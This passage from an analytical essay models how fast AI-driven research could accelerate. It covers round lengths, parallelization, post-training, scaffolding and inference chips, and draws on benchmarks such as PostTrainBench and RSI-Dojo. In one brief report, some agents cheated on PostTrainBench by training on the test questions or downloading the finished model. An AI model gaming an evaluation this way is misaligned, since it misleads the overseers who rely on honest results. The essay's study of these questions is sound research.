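Reinforcement learning can have a longer minimum duration. If a model is learning tasks that take an AI agent a whole day, the grader can't score a completed attempt until a day has passed. This minimum could rise as developers train models on longer projects.

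Trammell thinks these minimums can be lowered. Faster chips would lower them, but a developer with fixed hardware doesn't have that option. Training methods that need fewer sequential updates would also help. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for such methods and for tools that coordinate many AI agents, and proposes that the effective research input at any moment is limited by either the supply of researchers and chips or the technology for using them all at once, whichever is scarcer.

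That leads to three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual explosion follows. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology frontier as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it only keeps growing exponentially, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. An estimate of $r$ above 1 doesn't show which case applies, because it comes from a period when, in Trammell's view, research inputs were usually the tighter limit.

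Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. That would measure how well agents work in parallel. To estimate the minimum time a training run takes, a developer would also need to repeat a run with more and more chips and see when it stopped getting shorter.

### The phases Ord expects

If rounds reach a minimum length, the pace of progress from then on depends on how the gains change from round to round. Progress is linear if each round adds a fixed amount of improvement, and exponential if each round adds a fixed proportion. Ord finds exponential progress quite plausible and describes how an intelligence explosion would then unfold.

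At first, humans do all the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generation times fall from human towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. When generation times stop falling, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling could be a limit on intelligence itself, or something much lower, such as the best that current chips, neural networks or training data allow.

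In this account, the accelerating phase lasts only as long as rounds can get shorter. In Burtsev's model, it can also end as a research paradigm runs out of good ideas and the feedback becomes too weak to amplify further gains. This could happen while rounds are still getting shorter.

### The defence of continuous models

People who build continuous models generally don't expect anything to become infinite, and Ord, who defends the models on this point, isn't sure that anyone in the field does. An exponential can describe a population's growth well until food or space runs out. Similarly, an equation with a singularity can be useful if it fits part of the path better than equally simple alternatives. It might fit only briefly and still cover many orders of magnitude in capability.

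Chan and colleagues stop their calculation at a tenfold speed-up, noting that such models break down in the limit because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Li and colleagues recall a famous case of extrapolating such a curve to its limit. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

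Whether a curve has a singularity may also matter little over any realistic range. Ord gives two deliberately extreme examples. In one, the $n$th round takes $1/n$ times as long as the first and multiplies capability, $A$, by $2^A$. Capability never reaches infinity in finite time, but starting from $A=1$ it passes $10^{619}$ in the fourth round. In the other, the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ times as long as the first and adds only $1/n$ to capability. Capability reaches infinity in finite time, but after a million rounds it has risen by only about 14.

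The defence works only if the floor is too short to matter over the range a forecaster cares about. Solving Li and colleagues' equation for different delays gives an idea of how short it must be. The illustrative figures below use their values, with software initially doubling about every 4.5 months and the workforce not improving until the first delay has passed.

| Gain in software efficiency | No delay | One-week delay | Three-month delay |
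|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.9 months | 10.6 months | 16 months |
| 1,000-fold | 15.5 months | 17.5 months | 33 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16.6 months | 20 months | 43 months |

With a one-week delay, the continuous equation is about 13 percent too fast at a thousandfold gain, a small error compared with the uncertainty in $r$. With a three-month delay, the thousandfold gain takes more than twice as long as the equation predicts, and the error is already large at a tenfold gain. A forecaster can ignore the floor if rounds will soon take about a week, but not if they stay at three months. Anthropic's pretraining runs may already take about a week, but a full round also includes the work surrounding the run.

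A long delay also doesn't guarantee a slow transition. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to speed up research. In the fastest scenario, AI still goes from the model's threshold for AGI to its threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than one delay. The thresholds and the strength of the feedback are illustrative assumptions, but the scenario shows that a great deal can change within a single round. Ord adds that automation could be dangerous even if research didn't keep accelerating. If automation made research permanently ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

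## Improvements that need little or no retraining

A three-month delay slows the feedback loop only for improvements that depend on training a new model. Meanwhile, a developer can run its current model more efficiently, give it better tools and scaffolding, or continue training its existing weights. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Improvement | Compute it uses | When AI researchers benefit | What they gain |
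|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference | Small tests, sometimes a run to train a smaller model | Days, or weeks if a smaller model needs training | More or faster copies |
| Better tools and scaffolding | Tests, and often more inference on every later task | Hours to days | Better use of the same model |
| Post-training | Rollouts, weight updates, synthetic data | Days to months | A better model |

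### Cheaper inference

Quantisation makes inference more efficient by storing each weight in fewer bits, so that a chip moves less data for every token. Once tests show that quality holds up, the developer can switch its AI researchers to the quantised model and run more of them on the same chips.

Running more copies of an AI researcher helps less and less when compute for experiments is scarce. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and an even split of research chips, halving the chips each AI researcher needs raises research input by 37 percent, provided the developer rebalances chips between researchers and experiments. Even if AI researchers needed no chips, research input would rise only fourfold. More efficient inference also reduces the compute needed for rollouts and synthetic data, so some of the benefit goes to training.

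Some inference savings depend on training. Dean expects the smartest model at a leading company to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, partly through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs.

### Gains converted into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ is given an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated compute $C'$ to get the same score, the gain is $C'/C$. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

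| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
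| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements produced more than a fivefold gain, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a doubling every eight months to a fourfold gain every year. At those rates, a fivefold gain equals 14 to 19 months of progress.

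That comparison overstates the value of the enhancements, because extra training compute helps with almost everything, while most enhancements help with only a few kinds of task. InstructGPT, an early use of human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had low confidence in individual figures, and left open how large the combined gain would be. Developers also can't gain again from an enhancement their models already have. Step-by-step reasoning was a prompting technique in 2022, and today's reasoning models do it by default.

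For a developer with fixed hardware, the last column of the table matters most. The scaffold uses 80 times as much inference compute, so the same chips can run only an eightieth as many AI researchers. That alone makes research nine times slower if the parallel-research exponent is 0.5, and almost four times slower if it is 0.3. The scaffold is worth using only if it improves each researcher's work enough to outweigh this slowdown, or if the developer reserves it for the hardest problems.

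### How much post-training adds

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure in 2025 and found that, on three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained about as much from post-training as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If Anthropic's internal index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, the ten-point rise across the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pretraining losses corresponds to almost a fivefold increase in effective compute. Some of that rise presumably came from spending more compute on reinforcement learning rather than from better methods.

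Small developers can now improve a model noticeably with little compute. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes 18 days of reinforcement learning on 144 Nvidia H200s, starting from an existing model with 27 billion parameters. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long computer tasks, rose from 5.6 to 12.0 percent. Scores on six other tests rose by 0.4 to 4 points. The run used about 2,600 chip-days, or 0.3 percent of one day's chip-time for a developer with a million chips. The 18-day duration is harder to reduce because sessions ran to as many as a million tokens, and generating that many at 45 tokens a second takes more than six hours before the grader can score the attempt.

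Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the full process of frontier post-training is quickly becoming too resource-intensive for most researchers, as pretraining already was in early 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their compute.

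### The AI 2027 bet on post-training

In 2025, post-training seemed like it might largely replace bigger pretraining runs. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst who thinks OpenAI was alarmed to find the huge GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. It also thought that GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

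The AI 2027 compute forecast has the leading company do no large pretraining runs in 2027 and spend 90 to 95 percent of that year's training-run compute on post-training its big 2026 model. This shortens the training rounds from 11 months for the 2026 model to five and four months for the next two models, each of which adds half as much compute as the 2026 model used.

Even so, training and synthetic data for successors together take 60 percent of the company's chips in 2026 and still take 42 percent at the end of 2027. Post-training alone then uses about 2.9 million chips, three times as many as all the AI researchers use. Much of post-training is rollouts, which are inference, so it competes with the AI researchers for the same kind of chip time.

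Events in 2026 fit the forecast only partly. Anthropic's pretraining losses kept falling through the autumn, and it has scheduled another pretraining run for January 2027, so at least one leading company isn't stopping pretraining. But most of its 2026 models reportedly took less than $10^{26}$ operations, under a two-hundredth of what Dean assumed for the big 2026 model. Anthropic seems to have shortened its rounds by pretraining with little enough compute that it can do so repeatedly. Starting a new model's pretraining from its predecessor's weights could reduce the compute further.

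### AI agents as post-trainers

If AI agents can do post-training themselves, a round of it no longer has to wait for human staff. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested agents on 28 tasks, pairing each of four small pretrained models with each of seven target tests. For each task, the agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100. In March the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent. The pretrained models scored 7.5 percent without post-training, and their makers' post-trained versions scored 51.1 percent.

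Agents did best on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version, which had to be good at many other things, scored 67 percent. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading the finished model. In a feedback loop, such a fake improvement would waste a round of the loop.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reported a score of 27.9 percent for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of SmolLM3-3B, one of the four models, from 4.5 to 36.5 percent. The official version scores 44.8 percent, so the agent closed about four-fifths of the gap. The best agent in March closed just over a third, although that figure averages all four models. The tests used small models and ten-hour budgets,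 so they show that agents can carry out the process, but not that they can do it at the frontier.

The benchmark also provides a rare measurement of how research costs divide between labour and compute. Renting the GPU for all 28 tasks cost up to $840. Running Opus 4.6 as the researcher cost another $600 to $750, more than 40 percent of the total. Running GPT-5.2 instead cost less than $35, about 4 percent of its total, and it scored only two points lower. These are customer prices, but they suggest the best split depends heavily on which model does the research.

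An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 faced a small version of the allocation problem. It used almost six of its ten hours on a training run with 203,000 examples, which timed out without producing a usable result. It then trained on 20,000 examples and finally on 30,000, and the model's coding score rose from 0 to 37 percent.

### Research records as training data

Some chip time can serve both research and training. If an automated researcher's session leaves a record of what it tried and what worked, a developer can train the next model on that record.

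In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the basic step. They built 281 post-training tasks, mostly from published research, and had frontier models work on them in sessions of up to five hours. They discarded sessions that showed bad habits, cheating or no improvement, then fine-tuned two smaller models on the remaining 324. The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved its score on PostTrainBench from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up.

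That shows the records are useful, but Gao and colleagues ran the sessions to get training data, so the records were not a by-product of other work. They also came from stronger models than the ones trained on them. It is conjecture that a frontier model would gain as much from records of its own everyday research.

The need for such data may grow. Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues that developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-built software. Once AI surpasses the best humans, it will have to spend scarce compute constructing better examples itself. New methods invented by AI will also lack the millions of human-written explanations from which earlier models learned the old ones. Davidson expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration, partly because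 the developer can watch its AI researchers and build training tasks around their failures.

In Dean's budget, AI researchers use 6 percent of the chips in late 2027 and synthetic data uses 22 percent. If every research record replaced synthetic data that took the same chip-time to produce, the records would cover about a quarter of the need, which is a rough limit on the saving. The saving could be larger, because the experiments have already shown which ideas worked, and checking is a large part of the work of producing good data.

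### Chips that only run models

A chip that can only run inference causes no conflict between AI researchers and weight updates. Dean expects most AI researchers in 2027 to run on specialised inference chips. Among existing chips, the Cerebras WSE-3 is an extreme example of specialisation. By Dean's figures, it has the memory bandwidth of 5,800 H100s but only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as one H100. Storing a model of 10 trillion parameters at four bits each would take more than 110 WSE-3s.

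Inference chips can still run reinforcement learning rollouts and generate synthetic data. Suppose rollouts take 80 percent of a post-training run's chip-time. Moving them to inference chips leaves only 20 percent on general-purpose hardware, but the rollouts then displace automated AI researchers from the inference chips.

The developer also has to choose its mix of chips when it orders them, perhaps years before it knows how much training it will want to do. Any estimate of how many of a frontier developer's chips will be unable to train models is a guess. Even the inference chip Dean imagines for 2027 could train models, though it would have a smaller advantage over an H100 than it would have for inference.

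### Whether the gains run out

Forethought's model of continual retraining left out more efficient inference and post-training enhancements, but Forethought says large gains in these areas could allow a very fast takeoff without training from scratch. Ord expects the quickest improvement loops, such as redesigning a scaffold around an unchanged model, to run out of gains because they affect only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research.

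The reconstructed version of Forethought's spreadsheet can show how much depends on this. Let $A$ again be the efficiency of the newest methods and $F$ the effective compute in the model's training. Suppose the productivity of AI researchers is

$$A^{w}F^{1-w},$$

where $w$ is the part of the benefit that arrives without retraining. At $w=0$ everything has to wait for training, and at $w=1$ nothing does. With $r=1.5$ and the same starting values as before, the illustrative results are:

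| Part of the benefit that needs no retraining ($w$) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months |
| 0.25 | 11.5 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months |
| 0.75 | 6 months |
| 1 | 4 months |

These figures assume that the immediate gains never run out, which Ord disputes. Even gains that run out can save a lot of time. If better scaffolding doubled researchers' productivity on the first day and then never helped again, the explosion would take 10 months instead of 15, because most of the delay from retraining comes near the start. So these loops could make a takeoff much faster, as Davidson argues, even if Ord is right that they don't keep accelerating on their own.

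The evidence on scaffolding leans towards Ord's view. A bad scaffold can lower a good model's score. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 20.2 percent in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7 percent in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models. The choice of scaffold made no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. A good scaffold also doesn't make up for a weak model. When Gao and colleagues put eight models in the same scaffold, scores ranged from 7.7 to 36.4.

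Post-training is a less clear case. It changes the model, so Ord's argument about a fixed agent doesn't apply directly. Anthropic returned to new pretraining in 2026 while post-training was still producing gains, which suggests that post-training an old base model eventually becomes a worse use of compute than pretraining a new one.

A direct test would freeze a model's weights and let AI agents improve its scaffolding for several rounds, with the same total chip-time in each round so that the effect of extra inference isn't mistaken for a better design. A second version would allow post-training but no new pretraining. *TrainExplorer* already compares scaffolds around a single model, GLM-5.2, but the key measurement here is how the gains change from round to round. If each round brings half as many doublings of research output as the one before, and the first round doubles output, the total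 gain can be at most fourfold. If the gains hold steady for ten rounds, Davidson's fast takeoff becomes much more plausible.
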